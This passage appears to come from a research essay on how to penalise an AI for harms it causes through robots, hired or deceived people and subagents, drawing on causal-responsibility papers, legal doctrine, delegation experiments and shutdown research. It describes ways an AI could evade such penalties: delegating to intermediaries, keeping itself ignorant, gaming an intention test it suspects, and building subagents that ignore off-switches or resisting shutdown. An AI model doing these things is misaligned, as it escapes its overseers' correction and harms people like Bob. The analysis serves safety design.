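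An AI that builds a robot is in the same position as the assassin. If it had not started building on this turn, it would have started on the next, and the parcel would have left one turn later. Once the robot is running, the AI stands still, and changing that action would make no difference to the parcel. So if we change one action at a time and let the AI follow its policy afterwards, no action is a but-for cause of the parcel leaving. This test has the same gap as the stepwise baseline, though inaction rollouts would still catch the building step.

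The alternative is to vary the whole policy. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining the collective behaviour of several AI agents, replaces one agent's entire sequence of actions with a baseline policy, lets the others respond, and averages the outcome over repeated runs. The baseline can be random behaviour, an earlier trained policy or no action. If it is no action, the AI is held responsible for the whole loss, but, as with any inaction baseline, a rule that covers every kind of change then encourages offsetting.

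Other baselines do worse. Mu and Najib also judge whole strategies, but they compare each agent's conduct with the best it could have done to prevent the outcome. Suppose Alice decides on her own to take the parcel, and the AI could have blocked the door but did nothing. The loss then required both her trip and the AI's idleness, so their formula gives each a share of 1/2. An AI paying for such shares would have a reason to police its neighbours. (Mu and Najib don't present the measure as an account of moral responsibility.)

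A definition in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) is too lenient for charging an agent with effects it causes through others. It holds agents responsible for an outcome only if they could have taken an action certain to prevent it, whatever anyone else did. In the paper's main example, a lorry driver is not responsible for a collision because nothing the driver could have done was certain to avoid it. Because Alice has a key and might have gone in for her own reasons, an AI that could only lie to her or keep quiet could not have guaranteed that the parcel stayed put. The definition would therefore not hold the AI responsible for the parcel being moved, even if it had lied to her.

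Holding other agents' actions fixed can lead us to blame the wrong party. Triantafyllou and colleagues imagine a bodyguard who puts an antidote in a victim's water, and an assassin who sees this and poisons the wine instead. A later version of the Halpern–Pearl definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of death because, if the assassin had still poisoned the wine, an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim. By the same logic, if Bob hides his parcel in the attic and a robot searches until it finds and steals the parcel, Bob's choice of hiding place is a cause of the theft.

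Their own definition avoids this result, and they tested how much such corrections matter in a card game between two teams of two. For each of five deck sizes, they examined 50 games that one team failed to win. In most games where that team had 12 moves in total, the Halpern–Pearl definition wrongly included at least two of them among the causes. Correcting these errors changed the players' combined degrees of responsibility by a maximum of 50% to 112%, depending on the attribution method. The choice of counterfactual can therefore greatly affect how much responsibility agents are assigned, though the experiment did not test agents that build other agents.

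### How much of an effect passes through someone else

One can also measure how much of an AI's effect went through other agents. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) does this by comparing three scenarios. In the example of the AI's lie to Alice, the AI keeps quiet in the first scenario and she stays at home. In the second, which is what really happened, it lies and she fetches the parcel. In the third, the AI still lies, but Alice does what she did in the first, while everyone else acts as in the second. The parcel then stays in the house, so the whole effect of the lie passes through Alice.

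The researchers tested the idea on a simulation of treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. An AI recommends one of eight treatments at each step, and a clinician may override it. From simulated patients whose treatment failed, the researchers found 9,197 alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. Even when the clinician trusted the AI fairly well (0.6 on a scale where 1 means never overriding it), close to 40% of the AI's alternative actions had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician's responses. A human's reaction can therefore account for most of an AI action's effect.

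Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, split the total into two parts that always add up. Let $Y$ be the actual outcome, $Y_a$ the expected outcome had the agent taken another action, and $Y_I$ the expected outcome if only everyone's later choices had changed, as though that other action had been taken. Then

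$$Y_a - Y = (Y_I - Y) + (Y_a - Y_I).$$

The first bracket is the effect through agents and the second is the effect through the state of the world. In one failed treatment, overriding the AI at step 10 would have given an 82% chance of success. Later choices by the clinician and the AI account for 0.374 of this, or 45.6%, and changes in the patient's condition for the other 54.4%. The researchers then divide the agents' part between the clinician and the AI with the Shapley value. Over 8,728 alternative actions, simply adding the two separately measured effects missed the true total by up to 95%, whereas the Shapley shares always matched it. (If the clinician could not have foreseen the AI's responses, they would assign the clinician only 73.5% of the blame.)

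The robot's burglary belongs to the first bracket if we call the robot an agent, and to the second if we call it a machine like the cart, but the total is the same either way. Charging for the total effect therefore avoids the problem of defining subagents. Reducing the charge for effects that pass through free people would bring that problem back.

These shares can mislead. In another of their tests, a language model told two simulated robots which objects to pick up and where to deliver them. The researchers forced one robot to take the wrong object, and the language model responded by sending it to a different destination. The method attributed the agents' entire part of the effect to that robot and none to the language model, because the model could not directly change anything in the world. An AI that only gives instructions would always score zero under this method. Designers should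 therefore charge it for the total effect of its own instruction and ignore its share as an intermediary in someone else's action.

Both methods change one action and then let every agent, including the one that acted, respond. If an AI would have lied to Alice on the next turn anyway, its lie on this turn therefore has little or no measured effect. Both methods also need an assumption about how chance enters people's decisions, since it is impossible to tell from observed behaviour alone what someone would have done. In a second simulation, with six agents moving through a network, Triantafyllou and colleagues found that getting this assumption wrong could make the estimates much worse.

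### Charging robots for joint damage

Robots have already learned from penalties based on blame. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, consider robots that are harmless alone and harmful together, such as warehouse robots whose shelves block a narrow corridor when several pass at once. A central monitor calculates a joint penalty and divides it according to how much each robot could have reduced the damage. Let $R$ be the joint penalty, $R^*$ the largest possible one, and $R_i^{\min}$ the lowest that robot $i$ could have achieved by changing only what it controls. Apart from a tiny constant, robot $i$ pays a share of $R$ in proportion to

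$$b_i = \tfrac12\bigl(R^* + R - R_i^{\min}\bigr).$$

Each robot then plans again, putting its task first and reducing its own penalty second. In simulations of underwater sampling near coral, a shared kitchen and a warehouse, this reduced side effects more than the other methods tested, even when only half the robots changed their plans. In a test with two real wheeled robots, the share of harmful states they encountered fell from 40.33% to 10.33%. Comparing the damage with what each robot could have achieved, without the rescaling, lowered the share only to 38.86%.

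The method assumes that no robot's movements depend on another's actions, which rules out a robot that builds or steers another one. If we apply the formula to a builder anyway, it assigns the builder too little of the penalty. Suppose the joint penalty is 1, the largest possible, and an AI has built one robot and now stands idle with no control over it. The robot could have prevented all the damage, so its $b_i$ is 1. The AI's is 1/2, so it receives a third of the penalty. With ten robots, any one of which could have prevented the damage by staying away, the AI receives 1/21. Its share is small because the formula measures who could prevent the damage now, and an AI that has given up control no longer can.

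### Taking away the reason to use someone

Instead of penalizing the agent for an effect, designers can remove what it would gain from causing it. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) label parts of the world "delicate" if their desired state is hard to specify and manipulating them could easily do harm. People's political beliefs are one example. The agent evaluates each action by calculating its reward as though the delicate part had developed as it would under some default behaviour. It can still notice real changes there, but it gains nothing by causing them.

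In their toy example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path for a reward of 10. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates as though the person will still be in the way, so pushing is pointless, and it takes the long path for a reward of 1. If the person falls into the river by accident, this agent takes the short path.

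Applied to Alice, the method would calculate the AI's reward as if she had done what she would have done by default. If she would have stayed at home, the AI gains no reward by lying to her or paying her. Designers could also treat the inside of Bob's house as delicate. The AI would then gain nothing from removing the parcel by any means, including a robot or a cart. It would also lose its reason to ask Bob politely for the parcel.

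But path-specific objectives don't charge the AI for what it causes as a by-product. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) distinguishes an incentive to control something for the sake of reward from a broader kind that also covers side effects, and path-specific objectives remove only the first. Farquhar and colleagues show the difference in a simulated recommendation system whose users grow fonder of whatever they see. A path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but the drift continued, and even random recommendations caused some. An AI with this objective would have no reason to send Alice into the house. If it answered her question for some other reason and she went in, the objective would not charge it for the effects, whereas the but-for rule would charge it in full.

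### Paying for what people do with an answer

That full charge is the main objection to the but-for rule. If Alice goes in only because of what the AI told her, the AI's degree of responsibility is 1 whether it lied or told the truth. The rule would also charge the AI for much else that people freely do with its help, such as a burglar's use of its street directions or a fraudster's use of a letter it translated. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and alternative actions out of their measure, and acknowledge that moral judgements need both. A rule that charges an AI by causation alone also leaves them out.

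The objection is weaker against a penalty than against a ban, because the AI has to act on a forecast. If one in a thousand people who ask where a neighbour keeps something then steals it, the expected penalty for answering is 0.001, compared with 1 for a lie that is sure to send Alice into the house. With a sensible weight on the penalty, the AI could still answer nearly everyone.

The AI would still have a reason to make its answers vaguer, and the charge would be high whenever it could tell what someone was likely to do. A doctor's AI assistant that knows a patient will use its honest prognosis to refuse treatment would be charged almost as much as one that tricked the patient into refusing. A general impact penalty would also charge the AI for welcome results. If it teaches Alice to bake and she opens a shop, the shop exists because of the AI and counts as part of its impact. Turner's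 exemption for side effects that people cause would remove these charges, but it would also cover what Alice does when the AI hires her.

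## Intention, foresight and the intermediary's free choice

Criminal law and ordinary morality use narrower tests than causation alone: what someone expected to happen, what they were trying to achieve, and whether another person made a free choice in between. Each test separates some of the neighbour cases but also gives an AI something new to exploit.

### What the AI expected

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, measure how blameworthy an action is for an outcome. Let $P_a(\varphi)$ be the probability, estimated beforehand, that outcome $\varphi$ happens if the agent takes action $a$. Compared with an alternative $a'$, the action raises the probability by

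$$\delta = \max\bigl(0,\; P_a(\varphi) - P_{a'}(\varphi)\bigr).$$

The blame is smaller if the alternative would have cost the agent more. If $c$ is the cost of an action, the blameworthiness of $a$ relative to $a'$ is

$$\delta \cdot \frac{N - \max\bigl(c(a') - c(a),\, 0\bigr)}{N}.$$

The number $N$ is larger than any of the costs, and increasing it makes the costs matter less. The overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value that any alternative gives. By this measure, a man is hardly to blame for failing to save a friend if he could have done so only by dying.

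Suppose Alice asks where the parcel is, and the AI thinks she will take it with probability 0.9 if it answers and 0.1 if it refuses. Answering loses no reward, refusing loses 2 units, and $N$ is 10. Relative to refusing, answering has a blameworthiness of $0.8 \times 0.8$, or 0.64. The AI could also suggest that she ask Bob, which leaves a 0.2 chance of theft and loses 0.5 units. Relative to that suggestion, answering has a blameworthiness of $0.7 \times 0.95$, or about 0.67. This is the higher of the two values, so it is the degree of blameworthiness for answering.

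This measure, like an expected penalty under the but-for rule, distinguishes a lie that is sure to work from an ordinary truthful answer, but not from a truthful answer to someone whose plans the AI knows.

The formula compares an action with everything else the agent could have done, including intervening. Like Mu and Najib's measure, it would therefore give an AI a reason to intervene in what others do, limited only by the cost of intervening. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do use a default action, typically doing nothing, when they define *praise*, because otherwise a man would deserve praise for not shooting his friend. Designers could use the same default for blame, but they would again have to choose a baseline.

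An agent is also less to blame if it expects somebody else to do the damage anyway. In an example that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner take from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Jones poisons Smith, but if he had not, Black would have tried to persuade him to shoot Smith. If Black is certain to succeed, Smith dies whatever Jones does, so Jones has a blameworthiness of 0 despite intending to kill. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable and point out that such certainty is unrealistic. But near-certainty still makes blameworthiness very small. If a rival AI is 95% likely to send a robot for the parcel anyway, the blameworthiness for hiring Alice is at most 0.05.

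The same thing happens in groups. If every fisherman expects the others to overfish, each one's catch makes almost no difference to whether the stock collapses, and their degrees of blame can add up to far less than 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest also judging the fishermen as a single agent, whose blameworthiness is close to 1. This is easy to apply to an AI and its own robots, but harder to apply to thousands of copies of one AI working for different customers, because somebody has to decide whether they form a group.

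### Robots that each know too little

In Isaac Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun* (1957), the First Law of Robotics forbids robots to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The detective Elijah Baley works out how two robots could still commit a murder together. One mixes poison into a drink, on orders that make the job sound harmless. The other, which knows nothing about the poison, serves the drink. Baley concludes that the law covers only harm that a robot knows it is doing.

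On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, each robot's blameworthiness is about 0, because neither has any reason to think it is making a death more likely. The planner who gave both orders expected them to raise the probability of a death from about 0 to about 1, so the planner's blameworthiness is about 1. A constraint based on this measure would therefore identify the right party if it applied to the planner, but would find no one to blame if it were built into each robot separately.

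An AI that plans a burglary and divides the steps among robots that don't know the plan is fully blameworthy under a foresight rule. It could reduce its blameworthiness by keeping itself ignorant too, for example by telling a capable subagent to get the parcel by whatever method works and not to report the details. If it then estimates the chance of a burglary at 0.1, its blameworthiness is at most 0.1, even if a little thought would have raised the estimate to 0.7.

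Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow for this by letting the judge choose which probabilities to use. A driver who has had several beers may sincerely think an accident unlikely, and a doctor may not know about a drug's side effects because they didn't read the warnings. In both cases, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probability that the person should have had. This closes the loophole in principle, but designers then have to specify how much an AI should find out before it delegates. An AI that had to investigate everything a helper might do would be very slow to delegate.

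### What the AI was trying to achieve

Intention is a better candidate for separating the hired neighbour from the informed one, because the AI wants the parcel in the first case and may not care about it in the second. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome $o$ with action $a$ if some alternative $a'$ would have been just as good had $o$ been guaranteed anyway:

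$$U(a) \;\le\; U(a' \text{ with } o \text{ guaranteed}),$$

where $U$ is the utility that the agent expects. If the agent has several reasons for acting, $o$ becomes a set of outcomes. It has to be a smallest set that satisfies the inequality, which keeps side effects out.

In their example, a man burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys a neighbour's car. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

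Suppose the parcel is worth 10 to the AI and Alice charges 2, so hiring her is worth 8 and doing nothing is worth 0. If the parcel were sure to come out anyway, doing nothing would be worth 10 and the AI would not hire her, so the AI intends the parcel to come out. It also intends Alice's trip into the house, because a guaranteed trip would save it the fee. Ward and colleagues make the same point about a coffee-fetching robot that has to obtain beans, work the espresso machine and resist being switched off, and therefore intends all three. In the deceived neighbour's case, the AI also intends Alice's false belief.

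Now suppose the AI earns 1 for answering Alice's question helpfully and gets nothing from the parcel. Even if the parcel were sure to leave the house, keeping quiet would still earn 0, so the AI doesn't intend the theft. The but-for rule could not make this distinction. The distinction also fits the method of removing the AI's reason to use someone. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision through the outcome to its utility, and a path-specific objective removes such paths.

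The result depends on which alternatives we consider. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare an action with a *reference set*, which often contains only the default of doing nothing. Suppose the set instead contained only the option of sending a robot, which would also fetch the parcel but cost 5. Sending it would be worth 5 whether or not we guaranteed the parcel, and hiring Alice would still be worth 8, so the AI would count as intending only to save money. The reference set therefore has to include leaving the parcel where it is.

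Whether an outcome counts as intended also depends on how we describe it. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop, where hitting one man will stop it. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, whoever diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the man's death if the causal model has separate variables for the two, but intends the death if the model has a variable only for that. Similarly, the AI intends Alice to enter Bob's house, but not to enter *without his consent*, since its goal would be met equally well if he agreed. A ban on intending unauthorised entry might therefore never apply. It would be safer to forbid any intended entry that the AI knows, or should know, Bob hasn't agreed to.

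The main weakness of an intention rule is that it doesn't cover harm the AI foresees but doesn't want. An AI that is certain Alice will steal the parcel, but answers only to be helpful, doesn't intend the theft. Some legal definitions also include *indirect intent*, which covers almost certain side effects. Under these definitions, someone who blows up an aeroplane for the insurance indirectly intends to kill the people on board. Ward and colleagues leave out indirect intent, and adding it would bring back part of the foresight rule.

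### Reading intentions from behaviour

Designers usually can't observe an AI's goals directly, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test. An experimenter guarantees an outcome and watches whether the agent acts differently. If so, the outcome was one of the agent's reasons for its original behaviour. They prove that this test agrees with their definition for an agent that finds the best policy under every such intervention and chooses that policy over an alternative only when the agent strictly gains.

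The test gives sensible results in CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to reach a coin. One AI was trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin in front of it, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not by itself its reason for going there. Another AI, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it.

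Ward and colleagues then tried the test on GPT-4. Told to make a user say "banana", the model hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana, but continued when the user mentioned an apple. The result was less clear when GPT-4 was asked to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4. It translated them, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach the user to make explosives.

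The extra sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was about, in which case it had not intended to teach anyone to make C-4. Or it may have changed how the model weighed helpfulness against harmlessness, in which case the teaching may have been intentional. The test can't distinguish these explanations because it relies on the assumption that guaranteeing an outcome changes nothing else about how the agent sees its situation. Ward and colleagues add that checking every possible set of reasons is infeasible.

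An experimenter could test whether the AI intended the hired neighbour's errand by telling it that the parcel is already on its way out and seeing whether it withdraws its offer to Alice. An AI that suspected a test could make the errand look unintended by leaving the offer open, at the cost of one payment. If the AI had sent a hard-wired robot instead, the experimenter would have to test the AI rather than the robot, since the robot wouldn't change course no matter what anyone guaranteed.

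### A free and informed act

The third test concerns the intermediary instead of the AI. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré found a principle in both legal decisions and ordinary speech. When a person's free, deliberate and informed act brings about a harm, it breaks the causal chain between that harm and what someone else did earlier. In one of their examples, a man throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken. If a breeze revives the dying flames and a forest burns down, he has caused the fire, but if a stranger deliberately pours petrol on the flames, the stranger has caused it.

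By this principle, the AI causes the parcel's removal when it uses the robot or the cart, since neither makes a free choice. It also causes the removal when it deceives Alice, because she acts freely but without knowing the facts. When it answers her question truthfully, she acts freely and knows the facts, so the theft is hers alone. We wanted this result for the informed neighbour, even if the AI could predict what she would do.

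But the hired Alice also acts freely and knows the facts, so under the same principle her choice breaks the causal chain too. Hart and Honoré treated persuading or paying someone as a separate relationship, in which one person gives another a reason to act, and accepted that the law can hold the first person responsible on that ground. Designers who copied only the causal half of their account would leave a large gap, because an AI could easily avoid the charge by telling Alice everything and paying her well.

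Designers would also have to decide whose free acts break the causal chain. Hart and Honoré wrote about human beings. If a sufficiently capable robot could also break the chain, an AI would have a reason to build one that understood exactly what it was doing. The AI would have chosen the robot's goals, which seems a good reason to deny that the robot's choice is free. But some human choices may not be free either, such as Alice's if she can't pay her rent.

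### Innocent helpers and wilful causing

Criminal law treats someone who acts through an unwitting helper, called an *innocent agent*, as having done the act personally. In *R v Michael*, an English case from 1840, a mother gave a nurse a bottle of laudanum for her baby and said it was medicine. The nurse didn't use it, but the nurse's young child later gave some to the baby, who died. The judges upheld the mother's murder conviction, although she had never asked the child to help.

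The deceived neighbour is an innocent agent in this sense. A robot fits the doctrine even more easily, as does the ignorant pair in *The Naked Sun*. Applying the doctrine doesn't require deciding whether a robot is an agent, because the verdict is the same whether the intermediary is a tool or an innocent person.

American federal law goes further. Section 2(b) of Title 18 (*Principals*, United States Code, 2011) covers anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a federal offence if that person or another had performed it directly. That person is punished as a principal, just like someone who commits a crime directly. An opinion in *United States v. William Ruffin* quotes a reading under which this holds even if the helper is innocent and is the only one able to commit the offence. That reading would fit an AI without a body, which can't enter a house but can cause a person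 to enter one.

Section 2(a) covers the hired neighbour, since it punishes anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" a crime. Giving a burglar directions could count as aiding, but American courts generally require that the helper meant the crime to succeed. The law therefore combines causation, free choice and intention, and the intention requirement excludes most truthful answers from liability. If a similar rule applied to an AI, its designers or a monitor would have to judge what the AI intended, which Ward and colleagues found difficult with GPT-4.

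### Whether sharing uses up responsibility

Alice can be fully responsible for the burglary, and so can whoever hired her. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that responsibility "is not a bucket" with less left in it after somebody takes a share. The free-act principle is tempting because it treats responsibility as such a bucket, so that Alice's decision seems to leave none for the AI.

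This is a good reply to the claim that Alice's free choice automatically clears the AI. It also counts against rules that divide a fixed total of responsibility, such as the Shapley value, because an AI can't dilute its responsibility if there is no fixed total to divide.

Nozick's argument doesn't settle which contributions create responsibility. Publishing the plans of a bank's alarm system, one of Nozick's examples, does no harm unless somebody else decides to rob the bank. The AI's truthful answer is similar. If we drop the free-act principle for Nozick's reasons, we need another reason to excuse the answer, and the most obvious one is that the AI lacked intention.

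The table applies each rule to the five cases. In the first four, we assume that the AI wants the parcel, expects its plan to work and knows that Bob hasn't agreed. We also assume that the parcel would otherwise have stayed where it was, and that the law applies to the AI as it would to a person.

| Case | Foresight | Intention | Free-act principle | Rule like section 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Charged | Charged | Charged | Charged |
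| Rolling cart | Charged | Charged | Charged | Charged |
| Deceived neighbour | Charged | Charged | Charged | Charged |
| Hired neighbour | Charged | Charged | Excused, unless paying her counts separately | Charged |
| Informed neighbour | Charged according to how likely the theft seemed | Excused, unless the AI wanted the theft | Excused | Excused, unless the AI wanted the theft |

Penalizing an AI for the effects it intends separates the right cases, but intention is hard to observe. Penalizing it for the effects it foresees is easier to calculate, but this also penalizes honest answers to people whose plans it can guess. Designers could combine the two by penalizing the AI fully for intended effects, and for unintended side effects only when they are both serious and very likely. Someone would have to choose the threshold, and an AI could try to stay just below it.

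### How people judge delegators

An AI could also learn these distinctions from human judgements, as Naiff and Goel suggest for impact in general. But laboratory experiments show that people can be very lenient towards someone who delegates.

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, had groups of four students in Zurich divide 20 points. The first player could choose a fair split of 5 points each, or an unfair one that gave the first two players 9 each and the other two 1 each. In some versions, the first player could hand the choice to the second, who then had to choose. One of the last two players, picked at random, could then spend a point to take away up to seven points from the other players.

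When the first player chose the unfair split directly, recipients took an average of 4.27 points from them. When the first player delegated and the second chose the unfair split, recipients took 3.96 points from the second player and only 1.31 from the first, less than a third of the punishment for choosing it directly. First players seem to have expected this, because 56% delegated when recipients could punish, compared with 17% when they couldn't. Delegating was also the most profitable choice, earning first players 5.93 points on average, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair split directly.

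The leniency persisted when other groups played ten rounds. Punishment stayed at much the same level, and delegation rose from 53% of decisions in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five. Even letting a die choose reduced punishment somewhat. First players lost 2.98 points when the die landed on the unfair split, compared with 4.64 when they chose it directly.

Bartling and Fischbacher explain the pattern with a simple measure of responsibility, which predicted punishment better than measures based on outcomes or intentions. A player's responsibility is their share of the total rise in the probability of the unfair split. Based on the players' actual choices, that probability was about 39% at the start. Delegating raised it to 40%, and the second player's choice raised it to 100%. The delegator's share of the rise is therefore about 2%, but about a quarter of the points recipients deducted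 from the two players came from delegators.

The measure is much stricter when the delegator knows what the helper will do. If Bob's parcel has a 5% chance of disappearing and the AI raises this to 90% by hiring Alice, the AI's share is 0.85/0.95, or about 89%. The experiment didn't test this, because the first player could neither choose the second nor give instructions. It is better evidence about leaving a decision to someone than about hiring them to do a particular thing. A study by Coffman (2011), which Bartling and Fischbacher describe, comes closer to the hiring case. A dictator who took all the money from an intermediary, leaving nothing to share with the recipient, was punished less than one who kept the money directly. So people may be lenient toward the delegator even when the intermediary, like a robot, has no choice.

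Delegation can also change how delegators behave. In three experiments in *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), participants repeatedly either shared money with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and often close to nothing. Delegation doesn't always reduce what recipients get. In *Deciding to Delegate* (Ezquerra and Kujal, 2019), participants could choose whether to delegate. The nearly half who kept the decision gave less than the agents did, probably because the more selfish participants preferred to stay in control.

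### Learning a constraint from lenient judges

Suppose designers train a penalty on judgements like those in Zurich, so that the AI's penalty is 4.27 for taking the parcel directly and 1.31 for getting a freely acting helper to take it. If the parcel is worth 3 to the AI, it will stay out of the house and find a helper, having learned from the judges' leniency to prefer intermediaries. To deter delegation, designers would have to multiply the penalty by about 2.3. The penalty for direct acts of the same kind would then be about 9.8, and the AI would also give up many that were worth doing.

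The question that designers put to the judges may matter more than the weight. In the Zurich game, the first two players together lost 5.02 points when the first player was openly unfair and 5.27 when the second was unfair after delegation. The total hardly changed, but most of it shifted to the second player. A penalty trained on the total and applied entirely to the AI would remove the advantage of delegating. Designers could ask judges how much wrong everyone involved did in total. But this would also penalize the AI for Alice's theft in the informed case, unless the judges first decided whether the AI was involved at all.

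These numbers illustrate the risk, but we can't use them to predict its size. The Zurich participants judged other people in a game played for small sums, in which they had lost money themselves. People might be stricter with an AI that built a robot for a burglary, or more lenient if the robot seemed to act on its own.

### Delegating to machines

More recent experiments have people delegate to AI. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked participants to report ten private die rolls and paid them one US cent per point reported. In the first study, with 597 participants, about 95% of those who reported their own rolls were honest. Honesty fell to about 75% among those who wrote an explicit rule for a machine, about half among those who trained the machine by picking an example dataset, and about 15% among those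 who set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and the results were similar for those who delegated. People cheated more when they could be less precise about what they wanted. Köbis and colleagues suggest that a vague goal spares people the discomfort of explicitly requesting dishonesty. An AI that tells a subagent to get the parcel by whatever method works gives the same kind of instruction, and a foresight rule based only on the AI's own estimates would reward it for this.

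In later studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a language model. In the die-roll task, they asked models to cheat about as often as they asked people to. In a tax task, where the tax went to the Red Cross, they were slightly more dishonest with models, telling them to declare 82.9% of income on average, compared with 85.0% for people.

Human and machine agents differed much more in how often they complied than in what they were asked to do. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and about 60% in the tax task. An intermediary's free choice is therefore a practical safeguard as well as a possible excuse for whoever hired them. If an AI tried to hire people for a burglary, some would refuse, but the AI could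 avoid those refusals by building or prompting a machine instead.

These experiments tested what people asked AI models to do and whether the models obeyed, not whether an AI would delegate to escape a penalty. The models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) are now several generations old. Newer models may refuse more often, but within the study the oldest model, GPT-4, was the easiest to restrain.

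Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. General reminders about fairness and integrity had less effect than an outright ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message. The researchers added that ban themselves, and an AI writing instructions for its own subagent would have no reason to include it.

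## Requiring that whatever is built or hired obeys the same constraint

An AI has no reason to pass a ban on to its subagent unless its own rules require it. Designers could add that requirement by letting the AI build or hire only helpers that obey the same constraint it does. If this worked, an AI barred from Bob's house could send only robots that were also barred from it, so nobody would have to divide up the blame for a burglary afterwards.

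### Four things to control

In 2016, Armstrong listed four features of subagents that designers might control: their existence, creation, influence and independence. Armstrong suggested low-impact penalties to keep subagents from existing, but later found that these penalties usually permit building one. To prevent their creation, designers could restrict the AI to a fixed list of outputs, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, which would stop it from assembling a robot but also from doing much else.

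Controlling influence means letting subagents exist as long as they never become very important. This requires a formal measure of importance that matches what people ordinarily mean by the word, and a measure that detects a superintelligence may miss a robot that burgles one house. Controlling independence means making every subagent keep the original agent's values. If those values included a well-defined goal of shutting down on command, one command could stop the agent and all its subagents, but Armstrong noted that nobody had such a definition.

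The inheritance rule is a way of controlling independence. Most of the formal work on it concerns one particular constraint, obeying an off-switch.

### Passing on an off-switch

An AI is *corrigible* if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or turn it off. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) require that any new agents such an AI creates also be corrigible. They then look for a goal that would make an AI meet this requirement, using a three-step model in which the AI acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the AI acts again.

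Let $U_N$ be the score for normal work and $U_S$ the score for shutting down safely, including any machines the AI has built. Soares and colleagues examined a method called *utility indifference*. If nobody presses the button, the AI receives $U_N$. If somebody does, it receives $U_S$ plus a correction that depends on its first action $a$:

$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed};\, a] - E[U_S \mid \text{pressed};\, a].$$

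With the correction, the AI expects the same total utility whether or not the off-switch is pressed, so it won't give up any utility to make a press more or less likely. But the correction also removes its reason to pass the off-switch on to whatever it builds.

In their example, the AI writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose software that ignores the button is worth 10 in normal work, and software that obeys it is worth 9.99 because it takes slightly longer to write. After a press, the software that ignores the button leaves the machinery running, for a $U_S$ of −1,000, and the software that obeys it stops the machinery safely, for a $U_S$ of 0. The corrections are 1,010 and 9.99, so the totals after a press are 10 and 9.99. The AI therefore writes the software that ignores the button. Soares and colleagues prove that it would do so no matter how little time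 this saved or how much damage the machinery could do. They mention a version of the method by Armstrong that avoids this failure, but it makes the AI act as if it had false beliefs and so take bad gambles.

A more obvious repair is to penalise the AI for building machines without off-switches. Soares and colleagues object that an AI which still gains from unstoppable machines will search for one that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. The objection applies equally to a penalty for breaking the inheritance rule, and Armstrong's difficulties in defining a subagent suggest that the search would often succeed.

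Even with a perfect definition, designers would have to decide how many resources the AI should devote to passing on its constraint. This should not take priority over everything else, because the AI might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut everything down. In 2015, Soares and colleagues knew of no goal that met all their requirements.

### Later proofs about off-switches

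Some later results don't cover subagents. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves that an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent it from being pressed. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent looks at least one step ahead, that its preferences are transitive, and that its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available. Thornley calls an agent "shutdownable" if it shuts down when people want it to, and notes that corrigibility requires more, including good behaviour when the agent creates new subagents.

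This difference matters because an agent with a good enough subagent may not mind being turned off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) suggests that many agents would resist shutdown because they think they can do more good by staying on. An agent loses that reason if its subagent will finish the job equally well, so it could count as shutdownable while the subagent carried on. Thornley lists copying itself to new servers among the ways an AI could resist shutdown, but the subagent needn't be a copy.

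In Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, agents have no incentive to give some of their subagents a stop function. Holtman assumes that the agents' incentive to keep control of their subagents will be enough. That seems doubtful for an AI with an impact penalty, since a penalty for gaining power can give the AI a reason to give up control of the subagents it builds.

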